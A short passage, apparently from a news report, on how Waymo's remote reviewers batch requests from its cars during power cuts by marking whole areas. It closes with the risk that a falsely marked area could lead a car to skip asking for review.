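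Reviewers can also answer many requests at once when the requests share a cause. Waymo can now mark a whole area as having a power cut, so cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests. SFCTA reports that the company has begun to sort problems by priority but wouldn't say when it would increase its capacity to respond. A single area mark replaces thousands of separate decisions, so it needs better protection than any one request did. If somebody falsely marked an area, a car that mistook a working light for a dark one might drive on without first sending a request.
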